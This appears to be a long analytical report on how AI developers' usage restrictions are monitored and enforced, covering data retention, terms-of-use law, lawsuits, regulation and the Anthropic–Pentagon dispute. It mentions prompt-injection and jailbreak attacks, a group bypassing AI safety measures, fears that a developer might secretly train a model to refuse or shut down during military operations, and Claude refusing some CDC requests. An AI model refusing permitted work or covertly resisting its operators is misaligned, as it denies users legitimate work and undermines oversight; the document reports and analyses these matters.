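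Criminal resellers won't apply for approval. Anthropic describes a group that advertised cheap access to Claude but passed its customers' requests to a different model. The group also stole customers' login details and sold them to other resellers. Approval could help honest customers avoid such services if they can easily look up which resellers are approved. It will do much less about stolen keys, which developers have to detect from changes in usage.

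### Why monitoring needs stored conversations

Some misuse isn't visible in any single message. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps, which talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. Anthropic notes that the studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-playing service, and that neither the deception nor how the studio made money from it was apparent in any one exchange. A weapons group in Yemen split its work on a guided rocket across many sessions to hide its purpose. Filters blocked many but not all of its requests, and the group got as far as a test launch, which appears to have failed.

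An investigator with stored conversations can connect related messages, look for other accounts run by the same people, and apply a new filter to old messages. Anthropic recently searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Stored conversations can also help a wrongly banned customer, since a reviewer who can't read what the customer wrote has little basis for reversing the ban.

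This kind of monitoring had not covered businesses with zero data retention, an arrangement under which the AI developer doesn't store their prompts and outputs. The platform in the chikungunya case used a service with this arrangement to hide its users' requests. Anthropic probably learned as much as it did because the platform's developers also used Claude through other accounts.

The 30-day retention rule that came with Fable 5 in June 2026 removed this option for Anthropic's most capable models. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* explains that the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements and that companies couldn't opt out. The rule didn't affect consumers, whose conversations Anthropic was already storing. In a passage quoted on the website Hacker Neus, Anthropic promised to delete the business data automatically after 30 days unless a safety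 investigation or the law required it to keep them.

The privacy objection is that honest companies have to give up confidentiality because of what a few dishonest ones might do. A law firm may have promised its clients that no outsider will keep their documents. Once Anthropic stores them, a thief might steal them, an employee might read them after a false alarm, or a court might order their disclosure. The last risk is real. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 75 government requests for the content of users' data and disclosed data in response to 62.

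A 30-day limit reduces these risks but also makes monitoring less useful. The avian influenza researcher worked with Claude for several weeks, and a patient attacker could spread a project over several months. A longer period would catch more such cases but expose more of everyone else's data.

Anthropic dropped its data retention requirement in less than three months because customers objected so strongly, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. The replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, lets eligible companies hold the data themselves. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* reports that Anthropic promised this would be as private as zero retention. Until the system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable with zero data retention.

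That concession seems to conflict with the September threat report, in which Anthropic calls data retention necessary for safe access to its models' biology capabilities. Both positions can hold if the exempt customers are well-known companies whose identity and reputation make up for the missing records. But Anthropic found that the platform's scientists continued to reach Claude after the bans through partners with zero data retention. An exemption is therefore much riskier for a service that passes on access than for a hospital whose own staff use the model.

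OpenAI has taken another approach with Private Safety Processing, which CX Today describes as a way to monitor for misuse without keeping customers' prompts and outputs. If it works well, Anthropic's original rule was stricter than necessary. The likely weakness of OpenAI's approach is misuse that nobody recognises at the time, because the company can't reread conversations it didn't keep.

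## Whether the rules bind in law

A developer controls its own servers, so it can monitor use and close accounts without going to court. It needs a court to make a customer pay damages, to get an injunction (an order to do something or stop doing it), or to stop someone who was never its customer.

Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that US courts would do much to enforce developers' terms. They wrote that no developer had yet sought damages or an injunction for a breach, and they suspect that developers have held back because they might lose. These doubts don't extend to closing accounts, because a company can mostly choose whom it serves and so can drop a customer for breaking a rule that no court would enforce.

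### Do developers own the weights or the outputs?

A copyright owner can license a work on certain conditions and sue for infringement when users break them, as software companies often do. Copyright also binds people who never agreed to any terms. Henderson and Lemley therefore begin by asking whether developers have any copyright to rely on.

Developers probably have no copyright in a model's outputs. In 2023 the US Copyright Office announced that it would not register work that a machine produces without creative input from a human. It compared a prompt to the instructions a client gives an artist. Someone who asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare doesn't choose the rhymes or the words. A user who edits the poem heavily may own part of the result. The developer has an even weaker claim than the user, and most developers assign users whatever rights they do have.

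It is less clear whether copyright protects the weights. Copyright covers a program's object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though hardly anyone can read it. A developer could argue that weights should be covered too. Henderson and Lemley reply that software translates a programmer's text into object code, whereas training sets the weights automatically and nobody chooses the individual numbers. US copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and a set of weights may be little else. Henderson and Lemley cite no ruling on the question, so their view is a prediction. A judge might still find enough human authorship in a developer's choice of data and training methods.

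A developer could instead claim copyright in its collection of training data, but gathering whatever is on the internet involves little creativity, and the United States has no separate right in databases. It could also argue that the model contains copies of works the developer owns, but that would support authors who sue AI companies by arguing that models contain copies of their works. Copyright probably does protect the code that runs a model, but users can usually switch to other software that does the same job.

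### What a contract can add

Without copyright, a developer has to rely mainly on its contract. Most US courts hold users to a website's terms if the site gave them reasonable notice. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, treated terms as binding when a site makes users click to agree, but not when it merely posts them. Sites that mention the terms beside a login button fall in between. When Henderson and Lemley checked, ChatGPT was in this middle group, while Anthropic required people to accept its terms when they opened an account. A developer can fix this by adding a box that users must click to agree.

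Pre-emption, under which federal law displaces a state-law claim that duplicates or conflicts with it, is harder to fix. Copyright is federal law and contract law is state law, so a contract may fail if it recreates copyright over material that Congress left free for anyone to copy.

US courts disagree about when copyright law displaces a contract claim. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois and two neighbouring states, reasoned that contract claims differ in kind from infringement claims because they require an agreement. On that view, contract claims almost always survive. The Second Circuit, which includes New York, took a stricter view in 2022, holding that copyright law displaced a contract claim by the website Genius. Genius had transcribed song lyrics it didn't own and accused Google of copying the transcriptions in breach of its terms.

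In 2024 William Alsup, a judge in California, went further in a case that the social network X had brought against Bright Data, a company that collected and sold public posts. X's users owned those posts, and Alsup found that X was trying to create a private copyright system through terms that hundreds of millions of people had to accept. He thought the terms would also defeat fair use, the rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent.

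Competition clauses look vulnerable under the stricter decisions. Henderson and Lemley regard the Genius case as almost identical to distillation, because the developer doesn't own the text and complains that a rival copied it to make something else. A developer could answer that its clause forbids a purpose, not copying, since customers may freely paste Claude's answers into emails. But a clause that forbids competing starts to resemble a non-compete agreement. California law, which governs where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, disfavors these, though the state's courts have been more tolerant of agreements between businesses than of those that bind employees. The clauses may also be open to challenge under competition law.

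Bans on harmful use are more likely to be enforceable. A ban on impersonating real people protects their privacy and reputation, which copyright doesn't cover, and a ban on malicious code protects computer owners. Henderson and Lemley expect narrow, specific terms like these to hold up better than vague ones. On that view, Anthropic's ban on malware would be easier to enforce than a general ban on misinformation. But they warn that Alsup's reasoning could also apply to some bans on harmful use if other courts adopt it.

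A developer that wins on all these points may still recover little, because contract damages normally compensate the party that sues for its own losses. If a customer pays $200 for a subscription and uses it to write malware, the victims may lose millions, but the developer loses little more than the cost of an investigation and perhaps some reputation. A developer suing a rival could claim lost sales, but it would have to show which customers it would otherwise have kept and how much of the rival's success came from the outputs of the developer's model.

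Contracts also bind only those who agree to them. If a user posts 100,000 ChatGPT answers online and a company that has never dealt with OpenAI trains a model on them, OpenAI has no contract with that company. Henderson and Lemley thought that even the user might not be liable, because developers generally let people share their outputs. OpenAI has since closed part of this gap by banning users from supplying training material for rival models. The ban helps less against a user who posted the answers for another reason, and OpenAI still has no contract with the company that trained on them.

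### Why developers might not want to win

Developers trained their models on text from other people's websites, and many defend this in court as fair use. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit by authors over books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. A judge may have little sympathy for a company that trains on other people's writing but forbids others to train on its models' outputs.

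Winning could also hurt the developer. Websites increasingly add "do not train" clauses to their terms, and if OpenAI persuaded a court that such terms are binding, the websites could use the ruling against OpenAI. Henderson and Lemley suggest that similar reasoning may explain why Google hasn't sued the companies reported to have scraped YouTube. This gives developers a reason not to sue over distillation even when they have good evidence of it. The reason is weaker for malware or fraud, because a ruling that people may not use Claude to write ransomware wouldn't help a newspaper that objects to scraping.

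### The lawsuits so far

Henderson and Lemley's finding needs some qualification, because developers have now gone to court over misuse. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that had got into its Azure OpenAI Service, through which it sells OpenAI's models. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes how the group resold access to others, with instructions for making sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft's terms of use prohibited this.

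Yet Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) includes no claim for breach of those terms. It lists claims under laws on computer misuse, anti-circumvention, trademarks and racketeering, plus trespass and interference with contracts. A breach-of-contract claim would have been awkward, because the defendants allegedly used keys stolen from real customers and may never have agreed to Microsoft's terms. Microsoft also sued three people over their unauthorised entry, although as far as it could tell they had made no forbidden images.

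The court gave Microsoft remedies that it could not have obtained by closing accounts. CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* reports that the court allowed Microsoft to seize a web domain and redirect the traffic to its own investigators. The court also ordered early disclosure of evidence. By February 2025 Microsoft had identified several defendants it had first sued as unknown persons. Four of them appeared to live in Iran, Hong Kong, Britain and Vietnam, so Microsoft might struggle to collect any damages.

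OpenEvidence, a smaller company that runs an AI service for doctors, has tested contract terms more directly. In February 2025 it sued a rival, Pathway Medical, for breach of contract, among other claims. It alleged that Pathway used stolen credentials and dozens of "prompt injection" attacks (inputs meant to manipulate a model) to build a copycat product. In June it filed similar suits against two more companies, Doximity and Veracity Health.

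These suits have not produced a ruling on the main questions. OpenEvidence dropped the first, against Pathway, after Doximity bought the company, and planned to pursue the same allegations against Doximity (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025). A week later it settled with Veracity, which left one suit (*OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health*, 2025). Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) concludes that the Pathway case left the key issues it raised unanswered.

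The biggest known breach of a frontier developer's terms would be hard to take to court. *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic publicly asked for "rapid, coordinated action" by the industry and governments. Even if it won damages in California, it would have to collect them from companies in China. No frontier developer appears to have won damages or an injunction for a breach of its use restrictions, so Henderson and Lemley still seem right on that narrower point.

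### Other laws a developer can use

Each of the other legal routes covers a particular kind of wrong, and breaking a usage policy is rarely enough on its own.

| Legal route | What the developer must show | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | An agreement, a breach and a loss | Pre-emption, and putting a figure on the loss |
| Computer misuse | Entry to a system, or part of one, that the user had no right to enter | Customers do have a right to enter |
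| Anti-circumvention | The bypassing of a technical lock on a copyrighted work | Outputs and weights probably have no copyright |
| Trade secrets | Valuable information that the developer kept secret, and theft or other improper means | Reverse engineering is legal |
| Trespass to chattels (interference with someone's property) | Harm to the computers themselves | Ordinary requests rarely cause any |

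The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main US law on computer misuse. For years many courts applied it to people who were allowed to use a computer but used it in a way its owner had forbidden. The Supreme Court ended this in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that a person who may enter a system doesn't break this law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. A customer who asks Claude for malware from their own account has therefore broken Anthropic's policy but probably not the Act. Sending the same request with a stolen API key probably violates the Act as well as the policy.

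Jailbreaks fall between these cases. Some scholars argue that a user who gets past a model's refusals has entered a part of the system that was closed to them. Henderson and Lemley find this unconvincing, because the user has only asked a question in a way that the model will answer. Their view seems right for refusals that a user can defeat by rewording a prompt. It is less clearly right when someone opens new accounts under false names after a ban, because the developer has already told that person to stay out. Banning a user may therefore improve the developer's chances in a later court case.

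The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing technical locks on copyrighted works. In 2024 the Copyright Office took the position that getting around a model's guardrails isn't circumvention under the Act. Microsoft's claim may be stronger than most because Microsoft alleges that the stolen keys gave access to its software, which copyright can cover.

A developer can hardly call Claude's answers trade secrets, because they go to a great many customers. The instructions and reasoning hidden from users are better candidates. But the law lets people study a product to work out how it was made, and Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* notes that secrets learned this way get no protection. Terms of use can still help, because a company has to show that it took reasonable steps to keep its secret. A lawyer quoted by Mayer Brown thought OpenEvidence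 could use its terms this way.

Proving that a rival used the secret may be the hardest part. xAI sued OpenAI over secrets that former xAI employees had allegedly taken, and the judge dismissed the case because xAI hadn't tied the alleged theft to anything OpenAI itself did. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* points out that xAI would have had to show that OpenAI used the secrets if the case had continued. Someone who suspects distillation has a similar problem, because learning from the same public text can also lead two models to give similar answers.

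Trespass claims have mostly failed since California's highest court ruled in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) that the owner must show injury to its property, not just annoyance at how someone used it. X overcame an early challenge to such a claim in November 2024 by alleging that scraping had caused server failures. An AI developer's claim might also survive an early challenge if a distillation campaign slowed its service for other customers.

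### Hosted models and downloaded ones

Suppose one criminal writes ransomware with Claude and another writes it with an open-weights model whose licence forbids malware. Anthropic can close the first criminal's account. The open-weights developer has no account to close, so if it ever learned of the misuse, it would have to go to court, and its legal position would be weaker than Anthropic's.

Open-source licences usually work because the user needs the owner's permission to copy the work. A user who breaks the conditions loses that permission and infringes copyright. If copyright does not cover model weights, the user never needed permission, and breaking the conditions is not infringement. The developer may still have a contract with people who clicked to accept the licence on its official page, but others re-upload models with the licence changed or missing. People who download those copies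 may not have agreed to any terms.

Meta struggled to remove copies of its first Llama model after the model spread online without the company's approval in 2023. It sent takedown requests to sites that hosted copies, but gave up as the copies multiplied and some recipients contested the requests.

A restrictive licence can still deter honest users, as Klyman expected. A bank's lawyers will probably tell its engineers to respect the licence even if they expect the bank would win a lawsuit, because lawsuits are expensive.

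Public law avoids this weakness because it doesn't require a copyright in the model weights or a contract with the user. In August 2024, for example, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of websites that used modified open models to make sexual images of people without their consent. Henderson and Lemley generally prefer this approach. They want legislatures to decide which uses of AI are unlawful because legislatures, unlike AI companies, answer to the public. They acknowledge the drawback that the First Amendment stops American governments from banning some speech that a company may refuse to produce, such as certain hate speech.

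### When the customer is the one who needs a court

A provider can close an account without going to court, so a customer who thinks a ban was wrong has to start any legal action. The contract often makes that difficult. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, examined the terms of 86 generative AI tools and found that 51% required arbitration, in which a private arbitrator replaces the court, and 47% barred users from joining class actions. An earlier study of online terms across many industries found higher rates, 66% and 65%.

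Other terms were harsher. For a substantial majority of the tools, the terms required users to bring disputes in the provider's home jurisdiction, ruled out claims for negligence and capped damages. Nearly all let the provider, but not the user, change the terms at any time. A customer may therefore build a product under one set of use restrictions and find it forbidden under the next. Anthropic's ban on new cryptographic attacks, for example, took effect on the day the company announced it.

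Newman and Sawicki propose that lawmakers void some of the one-sided terms. They doubt this would be enough, because companies keep putting unenforceable terms in their contracts and users who don't know better obey them, so they also suggest penalties, especially for companies that combine several such terms. The reforms concern copyright and disputes, so they wouldn't legalise anything that a usage policy forbids, but they could make it easier for a wrongly banned business to recover its losses. The percentages cover a wide range of tools and don't show how any particular frontier developer treats its customers.

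### Protecting good-faith research

Henderson and Lemley's most practical worry is that legally doubtful terms still deter honest people. A university's lawyers may tell a researcher to drop a project because of a ban on jailbreaking that a criminal would ignore. Meta's Llama 3.2 policy forbade users from getting around its safety measures and made no exception for good-faith research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, once told users who infringed copyright at its expense that it would "come find You and collect that money from You". It removed the passage after objections from researchers who were testing whether such models reproduced copyrighted pictures. Henderson and Lemley add that AI companies have threatened researchers who published unwelcome results, sometimes by accusing them of distillation.

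Researchers have asked for a safe harbour, meaning a promise or law that protects people who test models in good faith. A promise not to sue would help little by itself, because developers rarely sue. They are more likely to close a researcher's account, which can end a project in a day. Useful protection would also have to cover access, for instance by requiring a human to review any ban on a researcher who has registered a test beforehand.

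Developers can object that criminals would claim to be researchers. This is a fair reason to attach conditions, such as limiting the harmful detail that researchers may publish and requiring them to report serious flaws privately first. It doesn't justify leaving the decision entirely to the company whose product is under test, which has an interest in the result. OpenAI's ban on "unsolicited safety testing" leaves the decision to OpenAI. The company does allow some testing through bug bounties and evaluators it chooses, but only by people and on topics it has approved.

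### Where public law relies on use restrictions

California's AI Transparency Act relies directly on private licence terms. It requires large providers of generative AI to put a hidden, traceable label in the content their systems make. A provider that licenses its system must include a term requiring the licensee to keep the labelling working, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has disabled it. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this will achieve much for open models, because they expect no legal enforcement of the licence term, which leaves licensees with very little incentive to comply. They may be slightly too pessimistic, because the Act itself, not only the contract, requires licensees to stop using the system after revocation. But somebody who downloaded an unlicensed copy from a third party may not count as a licensee.

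The EU's AI Act mainly regulates developers. Providers of general-purpose models must describe their acceptable use policies in the documentation they keep for regulators and in the information they give to businesses that build on the models, though some open-source models are exempt. The Act doesn't specify what a policy must forbid. Developers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must also assess and reduce that risk. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to show compliance. The measures it suggests include filters, training models to refuse, and limiting early access to vetted users.

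The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its sale in the EU and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that banned biological weapons in its policy and did nothing else might meet the duty to document its rules but would probably fail the duty to reduce systemic risk. A customer doesn't violate the Act merely by breaking the developer's policy.

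California's second relevant law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53), requires developers to publish a report before releasing a new frontier model, including any general restrictions on the model's use. The largest developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties on large developers and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law makes it a crime for customers to break a company's usage policy.

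### Can a policy bind the developer?

A use restriction limits what customers may do, but it doesn't by itself commit the developer to catching violators. A developer takes on more risk when it also describes its safeguards. If it says it monitors for weapons requests and bans offenders but does neither, it has made a false statement that customers may have relied on.

Under SB 53, a developer may not make materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risks from its models or how it manages them, and California's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. The largest developers must also follow their published frameworks, so a safeguard described in a framework is legally binding until the developer changes it.

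General consumer-protection law may cover other promises. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed against OpenAI on 1 June, opens with a paragraph that reads in full "Not so." The paragraph's footnote cites OpenAI's page on parental controls for ChatGPT, so Florida appears to be disputing something the company told parents. A complaint contains allegations, not findings, but this one shows that a state can use a developer's published assurances as the starting point for a lawsuit.

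Customers will find it harder to rely on such assurances themselves, because many of the contracts that Newman and Sawicki studied disclaim warranties and any promises made outside the contract. Like the competition clauses, these disclaimers bind only people who agreed to them. A hospital attacked with malware that someone else wrote with a chatbot never accepted the chatbot's terms, so a cap on damages in those terms wouldn't obviously apply to it. The hospital would still have to prove that the developer was careless and that the carelessness caused the attack. The developer's usage policy might help with part of this, since a company that forbids malware by name would struggle to argue that it didn't foresee someone asking for it.

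## The dispute over military use of Claude

In early 2026, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, declared Anthropic a risk to national security after the company refused to drop two restrictions on military use of Claude. Other customers that dislike Anthropic's terms can usually only negotiate or buy from another company.

### From a security clearance to an ultimatum

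US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, sets out the history, most of which is undisputed. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

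Anthropic supplied the Pentagon with separate models, called Claude Gov, under looser rules than those for its commercial models. By January 2026 the Claude Gov rules allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. They had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", which broadly means using weapons that choose and kill targets without a human decision.

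In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language.

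On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger and the second that it is essential.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone who did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even if it was unrelated to defence. He signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That same day Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the risk assessment and was negotiating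 with Amodei, emailed him that they were "very close here" to agreeing on a contract.

### Four rulings under two laws

Hegseth relied on a 2010 law and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, both of which let the Pentagon exclude suppliers who threaten the security of its systems. On 9 March Anthropic challenged the designation under the 2010 law in the federal trial court in San Francisco and the designation under the 2018 law in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

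| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision | Main ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | San Francisco | Blocked the 2010-law designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's contractor boycott for the time being | Anthropic was likely to win |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the 2018-Act designation | Courts should be slow to interfere with military purchasing in wartime |
| 27 August | San Francisco | Ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims | Retaliation for speech, lack of due process and misuse of the 2010 law |
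| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the 2018-Act designation, 2–1 | The Pentagon had enough reason to see a security risk |

The April decision was based on which side would suffer more while the case continued. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against courts managing how the Pentagon gets AI during an active conflict. The judges didn't decide whether the designation was lawful, and they agreed to hear the case quickly.

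In August Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. In his announcement, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael complained in a four-page assessment of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without criticising it publicly. Lin didn't believe this, because Anthropic had kept the same two restrictions for two years and nobody at the Pentagon had recorded a supply chain concern in that time.

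Lin also held that the 2010 law didn't cover Anthropic's conduct. The law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she read it as aimed at hidden attacks, not at a supplier who argues openly about contract terms. The Pentagon had also broken its own procedures. Its rules called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it, and the record contained no discussion of milder measures. The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth's boycott.

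But Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result a month later in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from doing work the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. According to the headline of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the majority attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal of contract terms and not to its speech.

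The two courts applied different laws, so their readings of those laws can both be correct, but their accounts of the government's motive are harder to reconcile. The majority's account has some support, since Anthropic had argued publicly for AI safety for years and the government acted only after Anthropic refused the contract term. However, Amodei's refusal was also a public statement, and Hegseth's reply dwelt on the company's ideology. If the Pentagon had cared only about the contract, it could have ended it without calling Anthropic an adversary.

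### Could Anthropic switch Claude off?

Michael warned in his assessment that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic replied with evidence, which the government didn't dispute, that it can't see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down once the model is running on the Pentagon's systems. To change anything, it has to train a new model, which the Pentagon tests before use.

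The government then changed its argument, telling the court in San Francisco that its true concern was that Anthropic might hide something in a future version, not that it had real-time access. A similar worry seems to have persuaded the D.C. Circuit's majority. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

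A model can refuse work that a government needs. In 2025 Claude turned down some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. But the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, Anthropic helped to fix the problem, and the record contains no sign of malice. This is a good reason to test a model on military tasks before relying on it, as the Pentagon already did.

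Hidden changes are a harder problem, because nobody can fully inspect how a model works. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The same is true of every frontier model, including whichever one replaces Claude. The government singled out Anthropic because it did not trust the company. A company that thinks a use is wrong has a motive to train its model against it, but if it planned to do so in secret, it would have done better to sign the contract without objecting.

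The government's conduct also suggests that it wasn't very worried. By mid-April, White House officials were discussing work with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and news reports said the National Security Agency was already using it.

### The position in December 2026

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson, who had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the May hearing, dissented from the ruling, disagreeing with the majority over what the 2018 Act counts as a supply chain risk. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words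 pointed to different threats.

The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would take the case. The prediction is a reasonable guess, but it is based on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive branch.

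Under the rulings so far, the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but Trump's wider ban and Hegseth's boycott have no effect. Contractors can therefore still use Claude for other work, such as writing marketing copy.

### The law or the supplier?

The government's best argument, which doesn't depend on sabotage, is about who should decide how the armed forces may act. Americans elect a president and a Congress to make those decisions and can vote them out, but nobody elected Anthropic. A company that forbids a lawful use through contract terms is adding a rule to those made by the public's representatives. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier that becomes essential to a mission and then keeps control over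 lawful uses.

Anthropic's proposed exceptions illustrated this argument. Michael testified that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them "in real time" for permission to cross one of the two lines. An officer who needs to stop an incoming attack can't wait for a software company's permission. Even if such calls were very rare, a commander would reasonably want to know in advance that Anthropic would agree.

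The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, also said the department had "no interest" in the uses Anthropic feared: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. This suggests that the Pentagon cared more about the principle than about the two uses. It also means that the Pentagon would have given up little at the time by accepting Anthropic's limits, although it might have expected to want such weapons later.

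Anthropic gave a different reason for each restriction. On autonomous weapons, it argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough and that a mistake could kill the wrong people. A manufacturer often knows better than its customer how its product fails, and an engine maker may refuse to sell an engine for an aircraft it wasn't built to power. Anthropic's reason would no longer apply if a later model were reliable enough. The Pentagon could answer that it does its own testing and is entitled to accept a risk, but the people most exposed to that risk would have no say in the purchase.

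Anthropic was concerned that allowing any "lawful" surveillance would permit too much. Amodei wrote to the Pentagon that AI enables kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". Suppose officials may lawfully read anyone's public posts. In the past they had time to read only a few people's. A model could read everyone's and compile a file on each person without breaking any rule that limits how an official reads one post.

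This second argument is important but gives Anthropic less authority. The company knows more than the Pentagon about Claude's errors, but it has no special standing to decide how much privacy Americans should have. Congress could settle the question by updating the law, which would bind every agency and supplier. Until it does, Anthropic can fairly say that a company isn't obliged to help with surveillance just because the law doesn't prohibit it.

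Much of the disagreement depends on whether a refusal to sell amounts to a veto. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, but he had also told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors. If another company will supply the same thing, Anthropic has only declined to take part. If every frontier developer refused, the government could fairly complain that a few companies were making military policy, though it could still build its own model or ask Congress for a law compelling the companies to sell.

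So the case for elected control is a good reason for the Pentagon to stop buying Claude, but a much weaker reason for the designation. Anthropic's lawyer made this point in May, and the government's lawyer answered that the Pentagon had to act quickly, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The government gave a better answer in the San Francisco case, where it argued that simply not buying Claude wouldn't remove it from products that other contractors supply. Lin replied that ordinary purchasing rules seemed to cover subcontractors too, and that Michael hadn't raised the problem in his assessment.

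### What both companies allow governments to do

Anthropic's Usage Policy lets it sign contracts with some governmental customers that adapt its restrictions to the customer's "public mission and legal authorities", if it judges the contract's limits and other safeguards adequate. Under the Claude Gov rules, Anthropic went as far as permitting offensive cyber operations for the Pentagon while banning unauthorised hacking for everyone else.

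In the clause, Anthropic concedes much of the government's argument. It accepts that a state may properly do things that a private person may not, and that legal authority is one reason to relax a restriction. But it keeps the final judgement about whether the remaining risks are acceptable. The clause also makes it harder to describe the company's position as a refusal to help the military fight.

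Klyman's objection to private exceptions matters more when the customer can spy on people or bomb them. The Pentagon's terms became widely known mainly because it and Anthropic had a dispute that went to court.

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's break with Anthropic. Hegseth's January order required "any lawful use" language in such contracts, so OpenAI presumably accepted it in some form. The agreement reportedly added a "safety layer". Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to Anthropic's staff, but OpenAI was a rival that had just won the business Anthropic lost.

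The Northern District of California order doesn't explain how the layer works. If it is a technical filter, it can block a request without anyone monitoring use, whereas Anthropic's restrictions were contractual promises that the company had no means of enforcing. A filter would have difficulty detecting mass surveillance from a single request to summarise some records, however. It could also block a legitimate request during an operation, which is the danger that worried Katsas and one that a contract term can't cause. If the layer is a filter, the Pentagon's preference for OpenAI's arrangement would suggest that it objected less to interruptions than to a supplier having the final say over use.

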